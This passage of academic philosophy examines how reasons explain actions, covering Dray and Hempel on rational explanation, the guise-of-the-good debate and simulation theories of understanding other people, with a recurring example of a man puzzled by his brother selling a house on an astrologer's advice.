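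But the brother may have no such belief. He may say that he does not know whether she can foresee anything, that following her advice is how a person should run his affairs, and that he would go on doing it even if it lost him money. The explanation now contains everything that led him to sell, and each step follows, but his brother on the telephone still does not understand the principle.

A defender of equilibrium can reply that the man has his answer about the sale, and that why anyone would live by such a principle is a new question. This is partly right, since a person can understand a chess player's move without knowing why she plays chess. But the man was puzzled from the beginning about how an astrologer's advice could be a reason to sell a house. He learns from the principle that his brother treats the advice as a reason, but not how it could be one, so part of his original question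 is still unanswered.

Dray himself seems to have felt this difficulty. In his note on "explanatory equilibrium" he says that we understand an act, in a sense, as long as the agent's principles require it. But when those principles are peculiar enough, we may know the explanation and still hesitate to say that we understand. He treats this hesitation as a sign of how far down the scale we have had to go. On this view, understanding has no sharp cutoff. The man understands his brother's sale less well than the reader understands Louis's withdrawal, although his explanation is just as complete.

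### Hempel's objection

Hempel thinks that a rational explanation of this kind does not explain the act at all. He sets out what he takes to be Dray's account in two lines:

- The agent was in a situation of type C.
- In a situation of type C, the thing to do is x.

The "situation" includes the agent's aims, his beliefs and any norms he accepts. In Louis's case it includes his designs on the Emperor and his expectation of a civil war, and x is withdrawing from Holland. Hempel requires an adequate explanation to give us good grounds for believing that the event took place. These two lines don't meet that requirement, because they show only that it would have been rational for Louis to withdraw, and he might have dithered all summer or failed to see what his own plans called for. Hempel cites John Passmore, who had made much the same objection to Dray, that we could justify what we did by appealing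 to a principle that had not influenced us in the slightest.

To close the gap, Hempel says, we have to add that Louis was rational, and to replace the principle with a generalization about what rational agents do. This gives what he calls Schema R:

- The agent was in a situation of type C.
- The agent was rational at the time.
- Any rational agent in a situation of type C will do x.
- So the agent did x.

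The conclusion now follows. But the third line describes how certain agents behave and does not recommend anything, so the explanation has become a covering law explanation. Hempel adds that to challenge an explanation of Louis's withdrawal, we would ask whether Louis was inclined to think withdrawing was the thing to do, not whether it really was. If he was, it makes no difference to the explanation whether we or the historian agree with him.

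Hempel also doubts that there is always such a thing as *the* thing to do. Suppose someone offers you a metal ball as a present, and you can draw it from either of two urns. The first contains platinum and lead balls, and the second gold and silver, in proportions you do not know. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead at 1000, 100, 10 and 1. If you follow a cautious rule, you make the worst possible result as good as you can, so you draw from the second urn, where you will get silver at worst. If you follow a hopeful rule, you aim for the best possible result and draw from the first. Each rule has its defenders, so two people with the same information and values can disagree about which urn to choose without either being mistaken.

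Something similar may be true of Louis. He was taking a risk that William would win quickly, and a more cautious king with the same beliefs and ambitions might have kept up the pressure on Holland. Dray could include Louis's attitude to risk among his principles and restore the match, if there was evidence for it elsewhere in Louis's conduct. Cases where several acts would serve equally well, like Bridges's cake and bottle of wine, are harder for Dray. A calculation can show at most that the cake was *a* sensible gift, and Dray should probably accept that.

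### What each side establishes

Hempel is right that an act can match a calculation without having resulted from it, as the neighbour's story about the newspaper shows. Dray would not deny this. He says that a historian who can work through a calculation may still be wrong, and that new evidence can always upset the equilibrium, for instance by showing that the agent did not know something the calculation depends on. He means his explanations to give the considerations that actually convinced the agent. But he does not explain what it takes for a consideration to convince an agent to act, rather than merely being one the agent could have acted on.

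But Schema R does not explain this either. Suppose the description of the woman's situation includes everything about her, including her fear of the dog, her wish for a newspaper and her belief that the shop is across the road. Suppose also that she is rational and that any rational agent in this situation will cross. It follows that she crossed, but not that she crossed because of the dog, which was her actual reason. The schema gives us grounds for believing that she crossed, which the neighbour could see from his window, but leaves open which of her reasons she acted on.

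Dray's own account of how reasons can be causes runs into the same difficulty. The historian Élie Halévy wrote that low wages and expensive bread caused a strike at Newcastle in 1816. Dray thinks we support such a claim by filling in the strikers' beliefs and circumstances until we can say that they would not have had sufficient reason to strike without the low wages and expensive bread. This works well for the strikers but not for the woman if the dog and the newspaper would each have been reason enough to cross, because she would still have sufficient reason without either one. Something else has to make the dog her reason, either the causal connection Davidson wanted or, as Hieronymi would say, the fact that she took the dog to settle the question.

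We can also ask what the premise that the agent was rational adds to Schema R. We often work out what people want by assuming that they act sensibly on their beliefs. If Henry reaches for a glass that he believes contains water, we conclude that he wants a drink. If he then pours it on a plant, we conclude that he wanted to water the plant, not that he was irrational. Hempel saw that the premise might therefore be true whatever people do, in which case it would explain nothing. He answers that we sometimes have good evidence that a person overlooked something he knew, forgot part of what he wanted or made a logical slip, especially if he was tired or in a hurry. This is a good answer. If the brother misreads the astrologer's letter late at night and puts the wrong house up for sale, we can explain this as a mistake without inventing a new wish or belief that would make it rational.

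The generalization in Schema R is harder to defend. In an earlier chapter of the same book, *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, Dray considers Hempel's suggestion that we rely on a law when we cite drought and sandstorms to explain why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California. A historian will not agree that farmers always leave dry land when they can reach damper land, because some stay. Hempel therefore proposes that populations tend to migrate to places with better living conditions. But Dray argues that the more general such a law becomes, the harder it is to think of anything it rules out. If it says only what people usually do, it no longer explains why these particular farmers left. "Any rational agent in Louis's situation will withdraw" has a similar problem. If the "situation" is only roughly like Louis's, the generalization is probably false, because sensible kings differ. If it includes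 every detail of Louis's beliefs, ambitions and attitude to risk, it is hard to see how anyone could test the generalization on a second king, and our confidence in it comes mostly from having worked through Louis's calculation.

Hempel has a partial answer to this. He accepts statistical laws as well as universal ones, because some good scientific explanations only make an event probable. In 1963, in a passage Hempel quotes, Dray asked whether we could completely explain an event, perhaps in a different sense of "completely", without showing that it had to happen. Hempel agrees that we can if we use statistical laws. He also suggests that we might treat the rational agent as an idealized model, like the ideal gas in physics. No real gas obeys the simple gas laws exactly, but many come close under a wide range of conditions, and physicists have more complicated laws for the deviations. So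 Hempel need not claim that all sensible kings would have withdrawn. But he still wants an explanation to give us grounds for expecting the act, and it is not clear that the man on the telephone is asking for this.

Suppose we give the man Schema R: his brother had this advice, this aim and this principle, he was rational at the time, and rational agents in that situation sell. The man agrees with all of it, but he already knew that his brother had sold the house and didn't need grounds for believing it. He is as puzzled as before. Dray is right that making an act predictable does not show its point, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why someone acted. Hempel is right that the agent might have had a point and not acted on it. A correct reasons explanation has to meet both demands. An explanation of the brother's sale can meet both and still leave his principle as strange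 as it was.

### The small red books

Davidson took his side of this argument from Hempel. He also listed Dray's book among recent works whose authors, he said, had urged philosophers to give up the idea that reasons explanations are causal. This was a little unfair, since Dray had written that "reasons, too, can be causes". The list also included most of a series of short books on philosophical psychology, edited by R. F. Holland, which Davidson later recalled as a "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". In *One Fell Swoop*, Sandis (2015) argues that by dismissing all these authors together, Davidson lost several distinctions that philosophers of action have largely ignored since.

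Sandis wants to reverse the verdict only in part. Many opponents of the causal view argued that a reason cannot cause the act it explains because the two are logically connected. Sandis agrees with Davidson that this does not follow, since we can describe an event in terms of its cause without confusing the event with the cause. He also accepts that anyone who rejects the causal view must say what else distinguishes the reason an agent acted on from the reasons she merely had.

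One distinction Sandis wants to recover is R. S. Peters's, between *his* reason for doing something and *the* reason why he did it. A man's own reason is the end he has in mind, while the reason why he acted may be something else, though the two can coincide. Peters thought the reason why Jones crossed the road might really be his desire for tobacco, in which case it would also be Jones's real reason. He allowed a separate kind of causal explanation for cases in which something goes wrong. Sandis complains that Davidson expects a single primary reason to be what the agent acted on, what explains the act and what justifies it from the agent's point of view, and that it is far from obvious that one thing can do all this. Peter Winch thought that to act for a reason is to follow a kind of rule, so that we understand the act through the norms of the society around it.

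Sandis illustrates an idea of A. I. Melden's about agency with someone who puts on rubber gloves because he is about to wash the dishes. If we ask why the event of his putting on the gloves took place, Melden could answer that it took place because he put them on, since by doing so he made the event happen. His reason, that he is about to wash the dishes, answers a different question, which is why he put them on. Sandis concludes that someone who asks about an act might want any of four things, because we should distinguish explaining an event from explaining why a person acted, and in each case distinguish making it intelligible from explaining why it actually happened.

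This helps with the dispute between Dray and Hempel. Dray mostly wants to make intelligible why a person acted, while Hempel wants to explain why something actually happened, so both could be right about much of what they say. It does less to answer Davidson. We can agree that the woman brought about her crossing of the road without learning anything about whether she did it because of the dog or the newspaper.

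It also doesn't quite locate the trouble with the astrologer. The man knows why his brother actually sold the house, so what he lacks must have to do with making the sale intelligible. If this means showing that his brother's principle called for the sale, he lacks nothing. But he does lack something if it means showing him what he could recognize as a reason for selling. Repeating the principle wouldn't help, because he wants to know what his brother sees in it.

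## The view that we must see something good in the act

A long tradition in philosophy holds that whatever the brother sees in his principle must be something good. The *guise of the good* is the thesis that whoever acts for a reason sees some good in what she does. In a draft paper, *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin traces it from Plato through Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant to its revival by Anscombe and Davidson. "Good" has a very wide sense here. An act can be good by being pleasant, useful, funny or owed to someone, and the agent may know that the bad in it far outweighs the good. She may also be mistaken about the good she sees. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, adds that she need not be able to put into words what she sees in the act.

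The usual argument for the thesis starts from the idea that an act done for a reason must make sense to the person doing it. If the woman is crossing the road for a reason of her own, her crossing must make some sense to her. An act makes sense to someone only if she sees something to be said for it, which means seeing some good in it. So the woman must see some good in crossing. Most of the dispute is about the second step, from making sense to seeing some good, and two examples have done the most to support that step.

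### Mud and radios

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. A hearer who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud, such as whether it symbolizes something, is delightful in some way, or gives him something of his own. Anscombe calls an answer of this kind a *desirability characterization*. Until the man gives one that we can make sense of, we can keep asking what the good of it is.

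Suppose he now goes into the garden and fills a saucer with mud. We know he wants mud and believes this is how to get it, and we can predict that he will do it again tomorrow, but we still don't know what he sees in it. The example is meant to show that a want can move someone to act without making his act intelligible.

The moral philosopher Warren Quinn imagines Radio Man, who is in an odd state that causes him to turn on every radio he sees. He does not do it to hear music or the news, or to bring about anything else. The state works much like a desire, since it will even make him cross a room to reach a radio. But he himself has no idea what turning it on is supposed to accomplish. Quinn concludes that such a state gives him no reason to turn on radios, and that a desire can supply a reason only if it involves seeing something good in its object.

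Radio Man is an awkward case for Davidson. An urge to turn on radios and a belief that this is a radio look like a primary reason, but Davidson also required the agent to see something in the act, and Radio Man sees nothing in it. Davidson relied more on this requirement in his later work. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman, 1992) quotes one of Davidson's examples, in which a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Davidson thought the cook would naturally express this desire by saying that improving the taste is desirable.

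### Dave in the road

Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, discusses the real case of a man called Dave. Late one night Dave was walking down a quiet street when he saw a car coming. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him, and this seemed to him to make perfect sense. He had never considered suicide and does not remember being sad. The car stopped in time, and the driver got out and demanded to know what Dave was doing. Dave had no idea, and about twenty-five years later he still could not explain it.

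Boswell uses the case to motivate what philosophers call the *Intelligibility Constraint*: if an agent does something for a reason, then doing it is intelligible to her. Dave's kneeling was not intelligible to him, so he did not kneel for a reason of his own. Boswell then changes the story so that Dave discovers, after months of psychotherapy, that he had repressed a fear of seeming a failure to his father and that his kneeling was a kind of prayer for forgiveness. The fear explains why he knelt, but it was not a reason for which he knelt, because he had no access to it at the time.

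Boswell holds that for an act to be intelligible to its agent, the agent must see a particular kind of good in it, such as pleasure, safety or beauty. Having some result in mind is not enough. Boswell borrows a case from Philip Clark in which someone spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh slightly more than the right one. He has no game or artwork in mind and cannot see why anyone would ask for a further reason. Thinking that one ought to do the act is not enough either, since Dave thought that.

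This helps Boswell answer an objection from Kieran Setiya. Raz had written that he could not choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines someone who hears that a woman is drinking coffee for this reason and protests that it makes no sense. Telling this person that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee would not help. Setiya argues that it should help if seeing an act as good makes it intelligible. Boswell agrees that it would not help, but he thinks it fails only because it leaves out what kind of good she sees. If she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we may wonder how she came to think so, but we can understand what she is trying to do.

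Boswell also tries to explain why "good" or "ought" alone explains so little. If acting for a reason is, by its nature, trying to do what there is reason to do, then "because I ought to" only repeats that the act meets this general aim, just as "because it's true" does when given as a reason for believing something. A reason has to indicate a particular way in which the act is worth doing.

One might reply that "I ought to" is a good answer as long as the agent can intelligibly think it, and that Dave could not. Boswell points out that we can easily make Dave's thought intelligible by supposing he believed that kneeling in front of the car was the only way to save five children tied down further along the road. His thought then makes sense to us because it involves saving lives, which is a particular kind of good.

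A second objection is that seeing a particular kind of good in an act may not be enough for the act to make sense to the agent. A miser might always judge that a bonus for his employees would be charitable, but if the idea doesn't move him, paying it may make no sense to him. The example draws on the work of Michael Stocker, who has argued that people can recognise a good without wanting it. Boswell answers that the miser accepts that the bonus would be charitable without really feeling or recognising its value, a difference many people will know from their own experience. But if an agent "really" sees the good in an act only when it moves her, the guise of the good becomes true by definition, and Kirwin warns defenders against making the thesis trivial in this way.

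Some philosophers think that desire presents its object as good, much as belief presents its object as true, so "good" need not be part of what we think. Boswell argues that, given his requirement, this view cannot explain intelligibility, because all desires would present their objects as good in the same way. If an appetite for a cake makes eating it intelligible, that is because the cake seems *tasty*, and tastiness is a property we attribute to the cake. Sergio Tenenbaum, who defends the view, suggests that a desire can instead have a particular perspective, such as envy. In his example, Sue throws stones at Ms. S's boat out of envy. Boswell replies that Sue may not know she is envious, in which case her envy cannot make the stone-throwing intelligible to her.

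Boswell's account explains the house sale case well. The brother finally defends his principle by saying that this is how a person should run his affairs. That is another bare "should", like Dave's, so it doesn't help the man on the telephone understand. Suppose the brother added that he has stopped lying awake over his decisions since he began following the astrologer. The man would now recognise a kind of good, peace of mind, and might begin to understand the principle even if he thought it a foolish way to achieve that.

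But the brother may have nothing to add, and Boswell's standard would then imply that he did not sell the house for a reason of his own, which is hard to believe. Unlike Dave, who was baffled by what he had done, the brother sees nothing strange in the sale and would do the same again. A defender can say, with Raz, that the brother sees some good in his principle that he cannot put into words. Perhaps he does, but if nothing he says or does supports this, the only reason to believe it is the guise of the good itself.

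### Doing something because it is bad

Velleman complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything intentionally unless he thinks it desirable. He wants to allow for people who are silly, disaffected or satanic. He mainly objects to the idea that to want something is to judge it good. Bernard Williams had a related doubt. On Orsi's reconstruction in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought that getting from wanting something to thinking of it as good takes an "extra step".

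Velleman grants that to want something is to regard it as something to be brought about, just as to believe something is to regard it as true. But a person who daydreams that he has won the lottery also regards this as true, in imagination, without judging that he has won. Belief counts as a judgment because it aims at getting the truth right, so we adjust our beliefs to the evidence. Velleman sees no sign that desire aims in the same way at getting the good right. It seems to aim only at what is attainable, since we can wish for things we know to be impossible but cannot desire them. On this view, we can desire something without judging it to be good.

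If this is right, desires can be perverse in a way that beliefs cannot. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because anyone who thinks it must regard it as false. But as Velleman says, crediting Stocker, people often desire things they think of as worthless or bad, and desire them as such. He adds that these desires belong to moods like silliness, self-destructiveness and despair.

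He thinks we can both desire things in this way and act for reasons of this kind. In his example, a bitter disappointment has left him in despair, and he stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because that seems an utterly worthless thing to do. He is not trying to feel better, since that seems as ridiculous to him as every other project. If smashing things struck him as good, even as good for a person in despair, he would avoid it.

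Anscombe had already discussed the most famous example of someone who pursues the bad, Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". She thought we could ask him what is good about evil, and that he might answer by condemning the good as slavish and inglorious. He would then be pursuing liberty, which is a good. Velleman calls Anscombe's version "a rather sappy Satan", who turns out to love the good after all.

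Raz would treat most such agents as Anscombe treats Satan. Someone who says he is doing a thing because it is bad may mean that it is bad for a person he enjoys hurting, or that other people think it bad and he wants to shock them. In each case he sees some good in doing it. Raz also considers a purer case, a "Luciferian" who wants to defy the limits of thought by making the badness of an act a reason for doing it. This is impossible, but he may irrationally believe he has done it. If he acts on this belief, his act is a rare exception to the guise of the good. If he is deceiving himself and the belief only disguises his real motive, he acts intentionally but not for a reason, so his act is not an exception to the thesis.

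These replies work better for Satan than for the man who smashes crockery in despair, since he wants neither to shock anyone nor to defy the limits of thought. But Velleman concedes that a person cannot act for reasons unless he cares about doing what is justified or, as Velleman prefers to put it, "what makes sense", and that smashing crockery makes sense in a mood of despair. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from the guise of reasons, the view that we desire to do only what we believe we have normative reason to do, and notes that Velleman seems to accept something like the second. Kirwin is content with that much and uses "good" for anything the agent takes to support her act. Boswell, too, remarks that "Guise of Justificatory Force" would be a better name. In this wide sense, the man does see some good in smashing plates, because it suits his despair.

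The concession makes the man who smashes crockery easier to understand, because we can see how the smashing fits his mood without having to think it is good for him or for anyone else. But it also makes the thesis much weaker. The claim that people who act for reasons see something fitting in what they do is far less controversial than the claim that they all pursue the good.

Setiya rejects even this weaker thesis. In one of his cases, a smoker who is going to quit at midnight decides to smoke a whole pack this evening because he won't be able to tomorrow. He will not enjoy the cigarettes, and he knows that quitting at midnight does nothing to justify smoking them. In another, a man runs out of his burning house and leaves his family inside. He agrees that the fire is a reason to go upstairs and rescue them and admits that it is no reason at all for him to run away, but it is still the reason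 for which he is running. Setiya thinks that to know what you are doing and why, you need only a true belief about which consideration is moving you, and you do not have to think that it justifies anything.

Kirwin accepts that people can act like this, and that they may be quite able to stop. But she thinks such actions are intentional only in a defective way. Since the smoker thinks there is nothing to be said for smoking, we want to ask him again why he is doing it. He can only repeat that he will not be able to smoke tomorrow. He may ask himself the same question, equally exasperated. He sees his own behaviour almost as another person would, and is not fully the author of what he does. For Kirwin, the guise of the good describes intentional action at its best.

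This defence seems better than insisting that the smoker must secretly see some good in the cigarettes. But it gives up the claim that everyone who acts for a reason sees some good in the act. It also means that we know the smoker's reason even though his behaviour makes little sense to us or to him.

### What the onlooker has to see

The guise of the good is a thesis about agents, but the man on the telephone is trying to understand someone else, who sold the house. The agent's position and the hearer's are easy to confuse because philosophers use "intelligible" for both. Wanting the mud is unintelligible to the hearer, whatever the man who wants it may think, while turning on radios is unintelligible to Radio Man himself. Boswell notices this difference. He says that Anscombe was concerned with what is intelligible absolutely, as a sentence may be, while his own constraint concerns our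 relation to our own actions.

One claim is that an agent who acts for a reason must see some good in the act. Another is that an interpreter, meaning anyone who tries to understand the act, must see some good in it. The first is about what must be true of the brother if he is to sell his house for a reason. Only the second is about what the man on the telephone needs to understand the sale.

The second claim does not follow from the first. The coffee drinker may see much good in drinking coffee while everyone around her is baffled. Setiya's example is a conversation between two onlookers, and nothing in it suggests that the coffee drinker herself is puzzled. Kirwin thinks that if she sincerely took her love of Sophocles to be a good reason and had some explanation of why, her coffee drinking would make sense to her. It could still make no sense to anyone else. Raz points out that his thesis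 does not even require people to think that others act in the belief that there is some good in what they do.

An onlooker can also understand an action when the agent does not. Dave's therapist may understand why he knelt, and a friend of Sue's may understand why she is throwing stones, while Dave and Sue do not. Still, neither the therapist nor the friend has found the reason for which Dave or Sue acted.

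The argument for the first claim cannot simply be repeated for the second. Its premise is that an act done for a reason must make sense to its agent, which is plausible because her view of the act helps make it the act it is. Kirwin observes that if the smoker is baffled by what he is doing, that counts against his doing it fully intentionally, whereas if we are baffled by it, we may only lack information. The brother sold his house for his reason whether or not anyone else can understand it.

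Anscombe held a stronger view that would connect the two claims. *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond 1981) quotes her requirement that the good the agent has in mind must really be "one of the many forms of good". A man who fetches mud because he thinks it will cure his gout may be wrong about the mud, but he is right that health is good. On this view, people can be mistaken about whether a thing has a desirable feature, but not about whether that feature is desirable. If so, anyone who acts for a reason is after something really good, and an interpreter who knows what is good should be able to recognise it.

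Raz's version of the thesis does not support this inference, because he allows that an agent may be wrong to think that a feature makes an act worth doing. Even if Anscombe is right, an interpreter need not share the agent's view. Kirwin gives the example of a man who spends thousands of dollars on new business cards to impress his horrible Wall Street colleagues. An onlooker who finds this ridiculous can still understand the purchase, as long as he knows that the man thinks their admiration worth having.

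A weaker claim about interpreters is more plausible. Perhaps we have to know what the agent saw in the act and be able to recognise it as something a person could find good. This goes beyond Dray's demand that the act follow from the agent's own principles. It also fits the woman who avoids the sleeping spaniel. If fear presents things as dangerous, a view Boswell mentions, a listener can see what she hoped to gain by crossing, although he knows that she was perfectly safe. The claim also fits the man on the telephone, who makes no progress while he hears only that one should follow the astrologer, but some once he hears about peace of mind.

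The case of the father who kills his daughter is more difficult. He says that honour required it, and nearly everyone recognises honour as a kind of good. So the listener has what the weaker claim requires, but still cannot see how killing a daughter could restore honour.

Boswell considers a similar worry about the woman who thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles. He says that she merely has an odd theory about honour, and that our puzzlement will go away once we learn how she arrived at it through familiar psychological mechanisms. This may be enough to defend the Intelligibility Constraint, which is about whether her act makes sense to her, but it is less convincing as an account of how we come to understand her. The history of her theory is an explanatory reason, like the bite that the woman with the dog no longer remembers. We could learn that a beloved teacher used to serve coffee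 whenever he read Sophocles aloud, and see how she came by her belief, without seeing how drinking coffee honours anyone. Similarly, a listener might learn how the father's village came to adopt its code and how his own father taught it to him. The listener would then know why the father believes that the killing restores his honour, but might be no closer to seeing how it could look that way to him.

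## The view that we must take the agent's point of view or share a way of life

A listener who knows how the father came by his code has learned about him much as a doctor learns about a patient. Many philosophers think the listener must instead take the agent's point of view to see how the killing, or the sale of the house, could look like the thing to do. Some of them mean that the listener must go through the agent's reasoning in his own imagination. Others mean that he must be familiar with the practices the agent grew up in or joined, which takes acquaintance more than imagination. People confuse these ideas when they talk of "getting inside" someone's world, but a person can do either without the other.

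### Collingwood's historian

Dray's idea that a historian must work through the agent's calculation goes back to the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943). In *The Idea of History*, published after his death, Collingwood contrasts human history with the history of the earth. Unlike the events recorded in layers of rock, past human actions express what people thought, and the historian looks "not at, but through" events to the thought in them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical psychologist who charts exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another. Philosophers in Collingwood's tradition think that even a perfect chart would leave out how the world looked to Lincoln.

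Collingwood's own example is an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of late Roman laws. A historian may be able to translate every word of it and still not know why the emperor issued it. To find out, he has to picture the situation the emperor was trying to deal with as the emperor saw it. Then he has to consider the possible responses and the reasons for each, as if the problem were his own, until he has gone through the process by which the emperor decided. In Collingwood's view, the historian brings everything he knows about politics to the problem, so he may notice along the way that the emperor solved it badly.

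Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, discusses a stranger claim of Collingwood's, that the historian can revive the emperor's very act of thinking, and not just a thought with the same content. Almost everyone who has noticed this claim rejects it, since one person's thought on Wednesday and another person's on Thursday seem to be two events. It would be enough for the man on the telephone to think what his brother thought, for the same reasons, without reviving his brother's act of thinking.

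Even so, Collingwood asks for more than explanatory equilibrium. The man reached equilibrium by treating his brother's principle as one of the facts and checking that the sale followed. Collingwood's historian has to see for himself what reasons there were for the edict. The man is much like a student who can check that a proof follows from its axioms without seeing why anyone would accept them.

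Philosophers of science in the middle of the twentieth century distrusted these ideas. They pointed out that we easily project our own concerns onto other people, and that even reliving an experience perfectly would not explain it. Dave, for example, lived through his own kneeling in the road and cannot explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy, Hempel held that putting ourselves in someone's place can suggest an explanation but cannot support one. Finding that I would have acted as the agent did is no evidence that people of her kind generally act that way.

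### Simulation in three steps

Philosophers now mostly discuss re-enactment under the name *simulation*. The current debate began in 1986 with papers by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal about how people work out what is in one another's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a simple example. Frank is standing outside Central Café, wants a beer, and believes he can buy one there. You are watching from across the street and want to know what he will do.

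First you match Frank's state of mind. You imagine wanting a beer and believing that the café sells it, and you set aside whatever is true only of you, such as your dislike of beer or your need to catch a train. Then you reason from what you have imagined, as you would from your own beliefs and desires, and decide to go in. Because the decision is only imagined, you don't act on it. Simulation theorists describe this as running your decision-making "off-line". Finally, you attribute the decision to Frank and expect him to go in.

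If Frank has already gone in and you want to know why, you have to work backwards, looking for beliefs and desires that would have led you to go in. If the first ones you try would not have done so, they probably don't match his, and he may have gone in for another reason, such as to meet his sister.

The main rival to simulation is the *theory-theory*, on which we understand other people by applying an internal theory of human behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes this as an exercise in theoretical reasoning. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* gives the example of the principle that a very thirsty person who believes there is a drink in a nearby refrigerator will decide to walk towards it. Someone who knows this principle can apply it as she would a principle about magnets. In the same way, she could predict that Frank will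 go into the café without imagining that she wants a beer. On this theory, we need a lot of information about what makes people tick. Simulation theorists think we can manage with much less because, as the *Mental Simulation* entry puts it, "we just do the ticking for them".

Much of this dispute is about what happens in the brain. Simulation theorists point out that picturing something uses some of the same brain areas as seeing it. They also cite patients with brain damage who have no visual experience of the left half of a scene and cannot imagine it either. This suggests that we can also use the machinery for seeing to imagine things. But picturing a banana is very different from going through someone's reasons for selling a house. According to the encyclopedia, there is little direct evidence that we imagine having a belief using the same mechanism that produces real beliefs. The case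 for this rests largely on the idea that evolution was unlikely to produce two mechanisms where one would do.

Heal thinks the basic question does not depend on such findings, because we can know a priori, by reflection alone, that simulation must play a substantial part in understanding people. This claim matters more for the man on the telephone, since he already has a rule that predicts what his brother does about money and it has not helped him.

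### Grasping a reason as a reason

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes Heal's view as a hybrid, in which simulation is mainly for states with rationally connected contents, such as beliefs, desires and decisions. We learn that Frank will slur his words if he drinks six beers by observing drinkers, and putting ourselves in his place adds little. But his belief that the café sells beer bears on whether to go in. To follow the connection between that belief and his decision to go in, we have to think about the café and the beer, as he does, and not just about Frank.

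Karsten Stueber has developed this view into an answer to Hempel. Though he partly sides with Dray, he thinks Dray made reasons explanations too unlike ordinary causal explanations, and he grants Hempel's main objection to them. He also accepts that when we explain why Frank entered the café by citing his belief and desire, we implicitly rely on generalizations about how beliefs and desires lead people to act. But those generalizations do not show that this belief and this desire were reasons for Frank to go in. In Stueber's view, the explanation works only if we can understand them as his reasons.

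Whether they were reasons for Frank depends on what else he thinks. He may have promised to drive someone home, or he may owe the owner money. The colour of the awning is irrelevant, unless a friend told him to wait under a green one. Nobody has managed to write down rules that pick out, for any situation, which of a person's thoughts bear on what he should do, a difficulty philosophers call the *frame problem*. Yet we can usually see what is relevant when we face a decision ourselves. Stueber concludes that we recognise what is relevant for someone else by taking up his question and re-enacting his thinking. If so, re-enactment helps to justify an explanation as well as to suggest one. In *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, Stueber argues that this same capacity marks out which beings and events we can explain by reasons.

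Daniel Hutto disagrees in *Understanding reasons without reenactment*, a comment on Stueber. He argues that in ordinary cases understanding a person's narrative is often enough, and that Stueber has not yet produced a convincing counterexample. Suppose a neighbour tells you that Frank's sister works at the café and that he collects her every Friday. You understand at once why Frank went in, before you have had much time to imagine anything. Stueber could reply that you followed the story only because you could tell what mattered in it, which is the ability he has in mind. This seems right, but then "re-enactment" covers nearly everything we do when we follow a story. The man has heard his brother's whole story, but his sense of what is relevant fails him at one point, the astrologer's advice.

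### Arriving at the agent's conclusion

Lilian O'Brien has defended a more radical view, which she calls *proceduralism*. Like Davidson, she thinks that a successful explanation shows us what the agent saw in her action, but she denies that citing a reason can do this. If a reason is a mental state, or what someone believes or wants, citing it does not make the act intelligible in the right way. If a reason is a fact that really counts in favour of the act, we cannot explain what people do for bad reasons, because no such fact exists in those cases. O'Brien proposes instead that to explain an action is to simulate the agent's deliberation, so that we come to see what the agent saw by reasoning to the same conclusion.

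Proceduralism works well for the man who took a taxi to a lecture that the lecturer had cancelled. There was in fact no reason to take the taxi, but anyone can reason from "the lecture begins at ten" and "it is twenty to ten" to looking for one. Proceduralism also explains why people with very different minds baffle us, since we cannot follow their reasoning from start to finish.

A drawback of this view is that an explanation is no longer simply a truth about the agent that holds whether or not anyone can follow it. O'Brien accepts this, but she still seems to need one such truth. The neighbour with the newspaper story can also reach the woman's conclusion by simulation. If we say that he simulated the wrong deliberation, we suppose that a different one was actually hers, and simulating it cannot be what made it hers.

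In a later draft, *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, O'Brien makes the stronger claim that we understand an action, in the way we normally want when we ask for reasons, only if we judge that it was rationally justified or at least rationally permissible. She imagines three people who wonder why Al Gore conceded the American presidential election of 2000. All three see a Republican presidency as a very weighty reason not to concede, and all hear that Gore followed a rule against contesting elections too strenuously, because doing so risks unrest. The first comes to think that Gore was right and has no more to ask. The second still cannot see why avoiding unrest should matter more than keeping the Republicans out, and begins to wonder why Gore was so preoccupied with unrest. The third would have fought on for longer, but feels the force of Gore's reasons and knows of nothing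 decisive against them. O'Brien thinks that the first and the third understand the concession, while the second understands, at most, something about Gore's psychology.

O'Brien also discusses Maria Ivanovna Morozova, a Soviet sniper who describes her first shot in Svetlana Alexievich's *The Unwomanly Face of War*. Morozova has decided to fire when it strikes her that the German officer is a human being. She begins to tremble, then pulls herself together and shoots. One reader may find Morozova's hesitation entirely justified, while another may think that her duty to her comrades weighed decisively against it. O'Brien supposes, for the sake of argument, that the second reader is right. In that case the first reader has misunderstood the hesitation, however well she seems to follow it, and nobody who sees the reasons correctly can fully understand it in this way.

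It follows that the man on the telephone cannot understand the sale in O'Brien's sense if he is right that an astrologer's advice is no reason to sell and his brother had no other reason. This explains his complaint. But his brother would not understand the sale either, since he is wrong about the reasons. That is surprising, because he knows exactly why he sold his house and is untroubled by it. O'Brien can correctly reply that he knows his own psychology but misjudges his reasons. But this reply makes her kind of understanding very close to agreement, and the man was not asking his brother to convince him.

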